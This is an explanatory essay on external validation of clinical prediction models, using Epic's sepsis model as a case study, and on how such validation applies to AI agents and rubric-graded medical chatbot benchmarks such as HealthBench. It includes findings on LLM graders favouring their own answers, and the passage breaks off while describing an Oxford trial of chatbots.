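# External validation of predictive models and of general-purpose AI agents: what carries over and what does not

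## What external validation is and what it assumes

External validation tests a finished predictive model on data from a population, site or period other than the one its developers used to build it. Medical statisticians have written much of the guidance on how to do it, because doctors often choose treatments based on estimated risk. They wrote it for fixed-task predictive models, which each map a defined set of inputs to one defined output. T-MACS, for example, estimates the probability that a patient who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain is having a heart attack. QRISK estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The basic steps of the test are the same whether the model is a regression equation or a deep neural network.

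In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 alone, and observe that clinics routinely use very few published models. One reason they give is that often nobody has fairly tested the model on the patients it would be used for.

### Internal, temporal and external validation

A model usually performs better on the data used to develop it than on new data, because fitting picks up chance patterns along with real ones. This is called overfitting. Collins and colleagues show how large the effect can be, using data from a trial of 20,207 patients. They fitted a model of death within 28 days to samples of different sizes, using four real predictors and ten columns of random noise. They then scored each model on the same sample it was fitted to, using the AUC, a ranking measure on which 0.5 is no better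 than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.815 on the full data, but on small samples it ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

Internal validation corrects for this overestimate using only data from the population in which the model was developed. One recommended method is bootstrapping, in which developers draw many samples from their own data, with replacement, and rebuild the model on each. They compare each rebuilt model's score on its own sample with its score on the original data, and subtract the average gap from the original model's score. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) cites a model of muscle injury in elite footballers whose ranking score fell from 0.64 to 0.59 after this correction. Chance alone would score 0.5, so the model lost about a third of its apparent advantage over chance.

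External validation tests a prediction model on people whose data were not used to develop it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, distinguish temporal validation, which uses patients from the same location at a different time, from geographic validation, which uses patients from a different location. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (2019) adds domain validation, which tests the model on a very different sort of patient, such as children if it was developed in adults. The test gets harder as the new patients differ more from the original ones. Good performance on similar patients is evidence of reproducibility, while good performance on dissimilar patients is evidence of transportability. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction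 models (part 2)*, recommend that every study make clear which of the two it examined.

Researchers conventionally develop a model and validate it internally, then validate it externally, and finally run an impact study, ideally a randomised trial, to test whether patients fare better when clinicians use the model. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) complain in *All models are local* that researchers rarely run impact studies, so external validation becomes the de facto test before deployment.

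Collins and colleagues dislike the word "validated" because it suggests an approval that no single study can give, when performance will vary between hospitals and over the decades. Sperrin and colleagues would call a model only "valid for" a particular population and setting. They also argue that if the development data are plentiful and already represent the patients the model will be used for, a careful internal validation may be enough, and a test in another country adds little. That seems right, and it implies that new data are worth having when they match the intended use better than the existing data do.

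### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), also called the c statistic, measures discrimination as the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the patients it assigns a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. The AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving every risk predicted by a well calibrated model would leave the AUC unchanged, even though every prediction would then be half what it should be.

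Riley and colleagues give an example of a model that discriminated well but was poorly calibrated at higher risks. It estimates the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack from eight predictors. They developed it using 2,188 patients from the western United States in a large trial, GUSTO-I, of whom 135 died, and then applied it to the trial's other 38,642 patients. The AUC was 0.81, and total deaths were close to the number predicted, with an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.01. But the calibration slope, which should be 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme, was only 0.72. A plot of predicted against observed risk showed that the two matched well up to about 15%, but that above 20% the model predicted too many deaths.

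Whether that matters depends on the decision. Doctors would probably treat a patient at high risk of death in the same way as one at very high risk, so Riley and colleagues judge that the model could still be useful at the lower risks where treatment decisions turn. (The test was also a fairly gentle one, since both groups of patients came from the same trial.)

### The test as a formula

Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, give a compact formal version. Write $f$ for the finished model, $X$ for the inputs and $Y$ for the outcome. A loss function $L(Y, f(X))$ measures how far a prediction fell from what happened. For a yes-or-no outcome a common choice is the squared error $(Y - f(X))^2$, whose average is the Brier score. Let $D = 1$ mark people from the source population, where the developers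 got their data, and $D = 0$ people from the target population, where someone intends to use the model. The quantity of interest is the expected loss in the target:

$$R(f) = E[\,L(Y, f(X)) \mid D = 0\,]$$

With a random sample of $n$ people from the target, and with both inputs and outcomes on record, the estimate is a plain average:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(Y_i, f(X_i))$$

The same average over source patients estimates the loss when $D = 1$. The two losses can differ because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model's developers built or tested it on and the data it is used on. If a model makes larger errors for older patients and the target hospital has a larger share of them, the source average will understate the loss there. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, call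 a characteristic such as age in this example a prediction error modifier.

Sometimes the target sample has inputs but no outcomes. Morrison and colleagues wanted to assess a lung cancer model from a screening trial for everyone in the United States eligible for screening. They had a national health survey with those people's characteristics but not their outcomes. They therefore weighted the source patients by their odds of belonging to the target sample given their characteristics, $\Pr(D=0 \mid X) / \Pr(D=1 \mid X)$, so that patients who resembled the target counted more. They combined these weights with a second statistical model that predicts the loss from a patient's characteristics. The resulting estimate converges on the true value if either the weights or the loss model is correct.

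The remedy requires two assumptions. People with the same $X$ must have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations, a situation known as covariate shift, and every kind of person in the target must have some chance of appearing in the source. Nobody can check the first assumption directly without outcomes from the target.

### What the formula needs

The formula is short, but an evaluator can only use it if five things hold.

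The function $f$ has to stay the same. For Riley and colleagues, external validation means applying the model "as originally specified", with no refitting. A hospital that adjusts the model to its own patients has made a new function, which Sperrin and colleagues would want it to validate again.

The inputs $X$ need a fixed form. Each record in the test data must contain the predictors that the model uses, with the values they would have when the model is used. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates, before an operation, the risk of death in the 28 days after it. Testing this model should not involve measurements taken during the operation, because surgeons would not have them beforehand.

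Someone must later observe and record the true outcome $Y$, which is the label an evaluator scores the prediction against. Riley and colleagues recommend checking that the same definition of the outcome applied to every patient, and that whoever determined it did not know the predictor values. Death within 30 days is among the clearest labels in medicine. Cancer recurrence within five years is harder to determine because some patients drop out of follow-up before then, and the evaluator's estimates have to account for their missing outcomes.

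External validation assumes that the model's output does not change the case being tested. The usual mathematics of machine learning likewise assumes that the process generating the data is "impervious to any model's predictions" (*Performative Prediction*, 2023). Old records meet this assumption because a new prediction cannot alter them. Silent mode also meets it, because the hospital runs the model on live cases and records its output without showing it to anyone or acting on it. Once doctors act on the output, the assumption may no longer hold.

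van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how badly this can mislead. In their hypothetical example a cancer centre wants to spare dying patients needless radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and reserves treatment for patients with good prospects, meaning slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The patients who lose the treatment are those it would have helped, and they die sooner, as the model predicted. Its AUC after deployment is as good as before or better.

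Evaluators also cannot rely on calibration to tell whether a deployed model is helping. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions. If outcomes still match the forecasts after doctors have acted on them, acting on the forecasts did not change the outcomes. A score that prompts effective treatment should look too pessimistic afterwards.

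Finally, the evaluator must be able to name the target population and draw a sample from it. Sperrin and colleagues imagine that Hospital A in Manchester uses T-MACS and Hospital B in London wants to use it too. T-MACS would be the same, but the patients would be different, so the earlier validation would not show how well the model works at Hospital B. If Hospital B has no usable data, its staff may have to rely on results from a Hospital C and argue about how much the two hospitals differ. Sperrin and colleagues call this a validation gap. Youssef and colleagues doubt that developers can always identify the target population in advance, because companies sell one product across many regions. They cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning score for hospital patients, as an example.

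A small calculation shows why the choice of population matters so much. Take a score that flags 80% of the patients who have a condition (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 90% of those who do not (its specificity). A doctor looking at a flag wants a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who really have the condition. With $p$ for the proportion of patients who have it,

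$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.1\,(1 - p)}$$

Here is the result for 1,000 patients in each of two hospitals:

| Share with the condition | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 of 100 patients | 90 of 900 patients | 80/170, about 47% |
| 2% | 16 of 20 patients | 98 of 980 patients | 16/114, about 14% |

The score catches the same proportion of sick patients and clears the same proportion of healthy ones in both hospitals. But a flag is right nearly half the time in the first hospital and only about one time in seven in the second. Reweighting the first hospital's records would not help if the flag were the only recorded input. That method assumes covariate shift, meaning that patients with the same flag are equally likely to be ill in both hospitals, and here they are not. The example also assumes that sensitivity and specificity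 stay constant, which favours the score. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, point out that case mix and local referral patterns can change how a model behaves, as well as how common the disease is.

### Agents and their configuration

An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and reacting to their results. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, similarly describes agent systems as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools for "a range of discretionary actions". A flight-booking agent, for instance, might search timetables, compare fares and enter a reservation in an airline's database.

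An AI agent's behavior depends on both its model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and its configuration. The configuration consists of the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the agent), the agent's tools and permissions, the documents it retrieves, and the sampling settings that control how much its output varies at random. Developers call the software around the model a "harness" or "scaffold", but they use these words so loosely that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) to clarify them. "Configuration" is the broader term because it also includes the prompt and the documents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its harness together.

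Agents differ from fixed-task models in five ways that affect validation. An agent accepts open inputs, such as free text and files, while a risk score accepts a set list of predictors. Many of an agent's tasks have no fixed label because more than one answer or course of action can be acceptable. Its weights often belong to a vendor that updates them, and *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) warns that nobody can therefore guarantee that its performance will last. It acts in many steps, and an error in one step can carry over into the next. The people who deploy it can also change its behaviour by rewriting a prompt, without changing the weights.

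## The Epic Sepsis Model: a fixed predictor tested in other hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's organs and often kills. Treating it early saves lives, so hospitals want to know who is about to develop it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn them. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, and outside researchers then found that it ranked patients by risk much less accurately than the company had reported.

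The model is a logistic regression, an equation that adds up weighted predictors and turns the sum into a risk. According to *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), Epic built it from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The predictors include vital signs, laboratory results and the antibiotics a patient has received. The software recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, the 2021 study's senior author, says the score is the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours.

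Epic sold the same equation to every customer. According to Youssef and colleagues, Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83, and later independent studies found 0.60 to 0.64. Contagion's *Evaluation of sepsis prediction tool raises questions about proprietary tools* gives the lower end of Epic's range as 0.76. In that article, Singh complained that the developer alone decides what goes into a model's confidential information sheet. Epic replied, in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, that its customers' administrators can see the full formula and its inputs. But seeing the formula doesn't tell a hospital how well it works on its own patients.

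### The Michigan study

Wong and colleagues tested the model on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The hospital computed scores for all admissions. The researchers left out stays in which a score could have triggered an alert, so that staff reactions would not bias the results. They worked out from the records which patients had developed sepsis, and when. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

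The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.

Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the sepsis patients the model missed. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. If clinicians reassessed a patient every time the score exceeded 6, to catch sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

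Epic disputed the study. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the disagreement to the definition of sepsis and its timing, not to a mistake in Epic's analysis. He considered the billing codes Epic had relied on too imprecise. Epic also argued that its model should be compared with the alternatives. Its director of nursing claims in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the model flagged 27% fewer patients than SIRS, an older checklist of signs of inflammation, and was also more sensitive. That comparison is fair, because a hospital that turns the model off will probably use some other rule. But the figures come from Epic's own analysis, and a model can produce fewer alerts than SIRS and still produce too many.

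The Michigan test met the usual conditions for an external validation. The hospital used the same equation Epic had sold elsewhere, and its records already held the inputs. The researchers had data on nearly all of the target population, scores that had not influenced anyone's care, and a rule for deciding from the records who had sepsis. They didn't need Epic's cooperation or an understanding of how the model worked, because they only had to compare scores with outcomes.

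### Three AUCs for one model

The label was the weakest part of the test, because sepsis has no single agreed definition and no obvious moment of onset. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied the same model at the same hospital, using 77,582 stays from 2018 to 2020. They took each patient's highest score up to some cut-off time, and tried three different cut-offs:

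| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that doctors were treating or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the first row, the model gets credit for "predicting" sepsis that had already begun. The second row is the usual test, and its result agrees with the earlier Michigan one. But in 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria, and an alert after they have done so is of limited use. The third row excludes those late predictions, and the model did no better than chance on the rest.

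Kamran and colleagues suspect that the model was picking up on doctors' suspicions, since antibiotics were among its predictors. That is probably part of the explanation, and another part is that less information is available early in a stay. They also built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. An evaluator could have reported any of the three results as the model's AUC at Michigan, so even when the predictor is fixed, someone has to decide which predictions matter.

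### Why no model stays validated

Even a better test at Michigan would have shown only how the model performed there at the time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives three reasons why the result may not hold elsewhere or later.

One reason is that patients vary between hospitals, even those with the same admission criteria. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the others. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere. The Epic model's performance also varied, and was worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends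 on hospital factors*.

Hospitals also measure things differently. Van Calster and colleagues describe a deep learning model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight and other respects, and to 0.52 when they also matched them on details such as scanner model and the priority of the order. The model had apparently learned much about how the hospital handled its patients, which would be little help in a hospital that handled them differently. Labels also vary. When seven expert radiologists checked 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they all agreed on only 52.

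Finally, patients and medicine change. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In 2001 it predicted an average risk of 5.6% for patients in Great Britain and Ireland, and 4.1% died. In 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. Its AUC showed no steady decline over those years, so anyone monitoring only discrimination would have missed the problem. Change can also be sudden. Michigan Medicine reported that when covid-19 arrived, sepsis alerts from the Epic model rose sharply at 24 hospitals, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations.

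Van Calster and colleagues therefore want more validation, at many sites and repeated over time. They question whether journals should require one external validation for every new model, partly because researchers may be tempted to report a single favourable setting.

How much should a hospital expect a model's AUC to vary? Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*, collected 1,603 external validations of 469 models that predict the course of cardiovascular disease. Half the models had been through two validations or fewer. For each model the researchers estimated $\tau$, the standard deviation of its AUC between settings, and they found an average of about 0.055. If $\mu$ is the model's average AUC and $s$ is the standard error of our estimate of it, then an approximate 95% range for the AUC in a new setting is

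$$\mu \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

More validations reduce $s$ but not $\tau$. Even with $s = 0$, a $\tau$ of 0.05 leaves a range of about 0.1 either way. A model with a well-established average AUC of 0.75 could therefore have an AUC of 0.65 or 0.85 at the next hospital, and more studies elsewhere would not narrow that range.

The Epic model's drop was larger than this, from 0.78, the middle of its reported range, to 0.63 at Michigan. If sepsis models vary about as much as cardiovascular ones, ordinary differences between hospitals would rarely produce such a large drop, so the disagreement over what counts as sepsis, and when it starts, probably explains some of it.

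### Testing at every site

Youssef and colleagues conclude that hospitals should stop treating external validation as the decisive test. They propose recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests the model before using it and again at intervals. Software companies already do something similar with the models they run. For a hospital the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The hospital runs the model on its own past records and compares the predictions with what happened.
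2. It runs the model on current patients in silent mode and later compares the output with the outcomes. A hospital without usable past records can start here.
3. It fine-tunes the model on the data from the silent period, adjusting it to local patients.
4. It starts showing the output to staff, keeps measuring performance, and retrains the model if performance drops.

Their main argument is about models with what they call operational inputs, which reflect how a hospital delivers care as well as the patient's biology. They say that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, we should wonder how that was possible. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, the later version of the proposal, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues add that staff at different hospitals respond differently to the same recommendation. A test on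 another hospital's records can't capture that difference.

Youssef and colleagues reject the objection that a hospital could safely rely on a test from a sufficiently similar hospital. They argue that nobody has a validated way to measure similarity between populations, and that two hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines. I think the third step has a more serious problem. The fine-tuned model needs a fresh test, and the hospital can't test it fairly on the data from the silent period because it has just fitted the model to them. It would need to leave some patients out of the fine-tuning data, or run a second silent period.

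Small hospitals would find this hard. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome (or without it, if that group is smaller). A hospital that admits 3,000 patients a year, 3% of whom develop sepsis, sees 90 cases a year, so it would have to run the model silently for 13 to 27 months to collect enough. Past records would shorten the wait if they contained all the model's inputs.

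Health Education England's *Local validation* (2023) reports interviews in which people doubted that every site could sustain the staff and resources for local validation and maintenance. Clinicians might not welcome the extra job of gatekeeping, and chances to learn it mostly arise at larger centres. The interviewees suggested that local specialists or central bodies could take on the work. A central body that tested one model for many small hospitals would be doing something close to external validation again, though with a better choice of hospitals.

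Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local study before a hospital uses a model, but the two groups disagree about whether tests at other hospitals are still worth much. I think they are, because a hospital has to choose which model to install before it can test one in silent mode, and poor results at several other hospitals are a good reason to choose a different model.

### What Epic changed

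Epic released version 2 in November 2022. The new version replaced the single equation with gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees. It is trained on each customer's past patients and uses Sepsis-3, a consensus definition based on organ dysfunction and suspected infection.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. To make the sites comparable, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

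| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 clearly improved on version 1, which ran silently on the same patients and did worse at every site, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 1 also illustrates Van Calster and colleagues' argument, because its AUC differed by 0.19 between the best and worst sites even though it used identical coefficients everywhere. Version 2 still had AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had shown signs of recognising sepsis.

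Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. Epic advises against relying on the score in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria in that window, so the study excluded them. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, by Dutta, McMurry and Tasi, found that the performance of version 2 still varied considerably with the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not study whether fewer patients died.

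### Where fixed models break the assumptions too

Some differences between agents and fixed models are only a matter of degree. The Epic model is about as simple as a deployed model gets, yet even it does not fully match the ideal of a fixed function that does not affect the patients it scores.

Once a hospital turns the alerts on, treatment that prevents sepsis can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues point out that we never observe what would have happened without the treatment. With sepsis, alerts can also bias the results in the model's favor. The Sepsis-3 definition counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if someone has ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and so help create the label that makes the alert count as correct.

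Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their 2026 results, because version 2 was already sending alerts during the study. They offer two reasons for thinking the effect was small: recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, and staff had been receiving alerts from version 1 beforehand, so their routines hardly changed. Both are reasonable, but neither rules it out. Running both versions silently would have been better, and the researchers say they could not do so because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. So silent mode is easiest to use before a hospital comes to rely on a model. (It is harder again for an agent, whose next step depends on the results of its last one.)

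Hospitals also configure fixed models, by choosing the score threshold that triggers an alert. A lower threshold produces more alerts, and a higher one misses more patients (MedCity News, 2021). Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8 for version 1, and a committee at Michigan chose 6. For version 2, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so one hospital could not simply copy another's setting. Still, the effect of changing a threshold is much easier to evaluate than the effect of changing an agent's prompt, because an evaluator with the stored scores can calculate the sensitivity and number of alerts at every threshold without running the model again, while a new prompt requires a new run of the agent.

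Results for the old version of Epic's model need not apply to the new one, and the same problem arises when a vendor updates a language model. Local training makes this worse because each customer now has a slightly different model, and Wong and colleagues could not say how version 2 performs without local training. The change was at least slow and visible. In August 2025, nearly three years after the release, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, for which the older studies remain relevant.

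## HealthBench and the Oxford trial of medical chatbots: open questions and answers without one correct label

The researchers who tested Epic's model disagreed about when sepsis begins, but they could still label every hospital stay as sepsis or not. A person who asks a chatbot about back pain decides what to type and gets several paragraphs of text, and many different replies could be good. Yost, Callas and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* that standards written for prediction models fit such tools badly.

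Most medical chatbots are simpler than agents because they only write replies. OpenAI built HealthBench to grade replies that have no single correct version. An Oxford-led randomised trial tested what happens when members of the public supply the inputs.

### How HealthBench scores a reply

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. Each ends with a user message, and the model being tested writes the reply. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, a list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade a free-form answer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) counts 48,562 different criteria. Each falls under accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following.

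Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Good content earns positive points, while errors and dangerous advice earn negative ones. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, describe how the points become a score. Write $w_i$ for the points attached to criterion $i$, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the reply meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

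A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn. A model's overall score is the average of these scores over all conversations, limited to the range 0 to 1.

GPT-4.1, a language model, grades each reply by reading it with the conversation and checking whether it meets each criterion separately. Grading one criterion at a time seems to help. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a similar medical benchmark, a rubric grader's scores correlated at 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a standard model judge.

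### How the weights can decide the winner

Suppose a user asks what to do about back pain that started yesterday. Two doctors agree on four criteria but give them slightly different points (the example is invented):

| Criterion | First doctor | Second doctor | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need emergency care, such as loss of bladder control | +10 | +8 | met | not met |
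| Asks about other medicines before suggesting ibuprofen | +3 | +4 | not met | met |
| Advises the user to stay active | +3 | +4 | not met | met |
| Recommends a scan straight away, without a reason | −2 | −2 | met | not met |

A reply can earn at most 16 points under either weighting. With the first doctor's points, reply A gets 8/16, or 0.50, and reply B gets 6/16, or 0.38. With the second doctor's points, the two scores swap.

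Both weightings are reasonable. The first doctor worries most about the rare patient who could be permanently injured. The second thinks nearly everyone with back pain needs the ordinary advice and very few need the warning. They agree about the medicine and what each reply contains, so they couldn't settle which reply is better by learning more about the replies.

Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench rubric that both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for the same advice to stop a medication, apparently because several physicians had written criteria and nobody had reconciled them. Another rubric deducted 8 points for correct first-aid instructions.

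The choice of weights can change a ranking in practice. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether models recognise how urgently someone needs care. When its researchers gave the four levels of urgency equal weight, some models moved by up to three places, but the best and worst models stayed where they were. Equal weights do not clearly solve the problem of choosing weights, since *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) reports more accurate evaluations on four benchmarks when criteria are weighted by importance.

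Anyone who has stored the grader's verdicts can recalculate the scores under several weightings and check whether the same model still ranks first, much as a hospital can try different alert thresholds on stored sepsis scores.

### How far the grader agrees with physicians

To check how well GPT-4.1 grades replies, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709. Macro F1 weights performance on met and unmet criteria equally, and a perfect score is 1. Physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), GPT-4.1 did at least as well as the average physician in five of seven themes.

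GPT-4.1 is a reasonable substitute for one more physician grader, but one physician's opinion is an unreliable label. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. Since 94% of cases had exactly two graders, most disagreements were ties.

The check also covered only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, while most of HealthBench's criteria are each specific to one conversation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that HealthBench's developers refined their criteria for their grader. Agreement may therefore be lower on criteria without such refinement.

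Hisada and colleagues tested graders on more specific criteria. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had physicians judge replies to most of them. Two physicians judging the same criterion agreed 75.6% of the time. The researchers then settled the disagreements and compared nine model graders with the final labels. The best grader's F1 was 0.85, and all nine scored above 0.76, the F1 for individual physicians compared with each other. But the researchers compared the graders with settled labels and each physician with one colleague's first opinion, a noisier target, so the scores don't show that the graders are better than doctors at judging medical advice.

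The disagreements may not be random. In *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses Chinese online consultations, GPT-5 agreed with physicians less on criteria that earn points (0.77 on a scale corrected for chance) than on those that deduct them (0.92), and the physicians were more willing to give credit. This kind of error lowers every model's score but may not change the ranking. Similarly, *ClinConsensus* (2026), another Chinese benchmark, compared two graders on 11 models and found that one was stricter with every model, but the ranking stayed broadly the same.

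### Graders that favour their own answers

Rankings are less reliable when the grader is related to one of the models it grades. Pombal and colleagues first studied tasks where a program can check the result, such as writing a text without commas. Some models were more than 50% more likely to pass a reply that had failed a criterion if they had written the reply themselves. On HealthBench, this bias moved scores by up to 10 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points. The study measured the HealthBench bias against a majority vote of five models, because no physician had judged the replies.

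Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written which. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven models did, by 1.22 places on average. Giving the models a rubric did not remove this bias. Telling them which model had written each answer reduced it slightly.

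Every comparison concerns the same answer, so the design accounts for the possibility that a model ranks its own answers highly because they are good. It can't show whether the model that wrote an answer or the other models came closer to what a physician would say. Still, if models ranked their own answers higher than the others did because they judged them more accurately, it would be odd for all eight to do so, including those whose answers ranked near the bottom.

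A model grader is harder to blind than a doctor who determines a patient's outcome, because hiding the author's name does not hide a familiar style. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of graders from different developers reduces the bias without eliminating it. Panels may also help less as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites evidence from 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and graders that share a mistake will outvote one that doesn't.

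The length of a reply can affect automated graders' scores too. HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 cases based on clinicians' queries, therefore adjusts its scores for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

### A rubric in another country

The right advice about chest pain differs between Brazil and Japan because their ambulance numbers differ, whereas death within 30 days means the same thing in both countries. Hisada and colleagues took a HealthBench conversation written in Brazilian Portuguese and graded the same replies with two Japanese versions of its rubric, one translated by machine and the other adapted to Japan by physicians. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, the Japanese ambulance number, and not to drive. Its reply scored 0.51 on the translated rubric and 0.84 on the adapted one. The translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers, so none of 54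 replies from 18 models met its criterion about calling an ambulance, while 48 met the criterion on the adapted rubric.

In conversations that were identical in both versions, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria. Some of that is noise, since 7.3% of verdicts changed even when the wording was the same. The 18 models ranked similarly under both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means the same order.

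A hospital in Osaka could therefore use the translated rubric to compare models roughly, but not to decide whether a model's advice was good enough for its patients. A hospital validating a fixed predictive model can usually keep the definition of the outcome, but one using this rubric may have to validate the rubric first.

### The Oxford trial

Even a perfect rubric would grade only the model's reply to the message it received. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which ordinary people wrote the messages. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults online, selected to match UK demographics. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it,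 such as seeing a GP or going to A&E.

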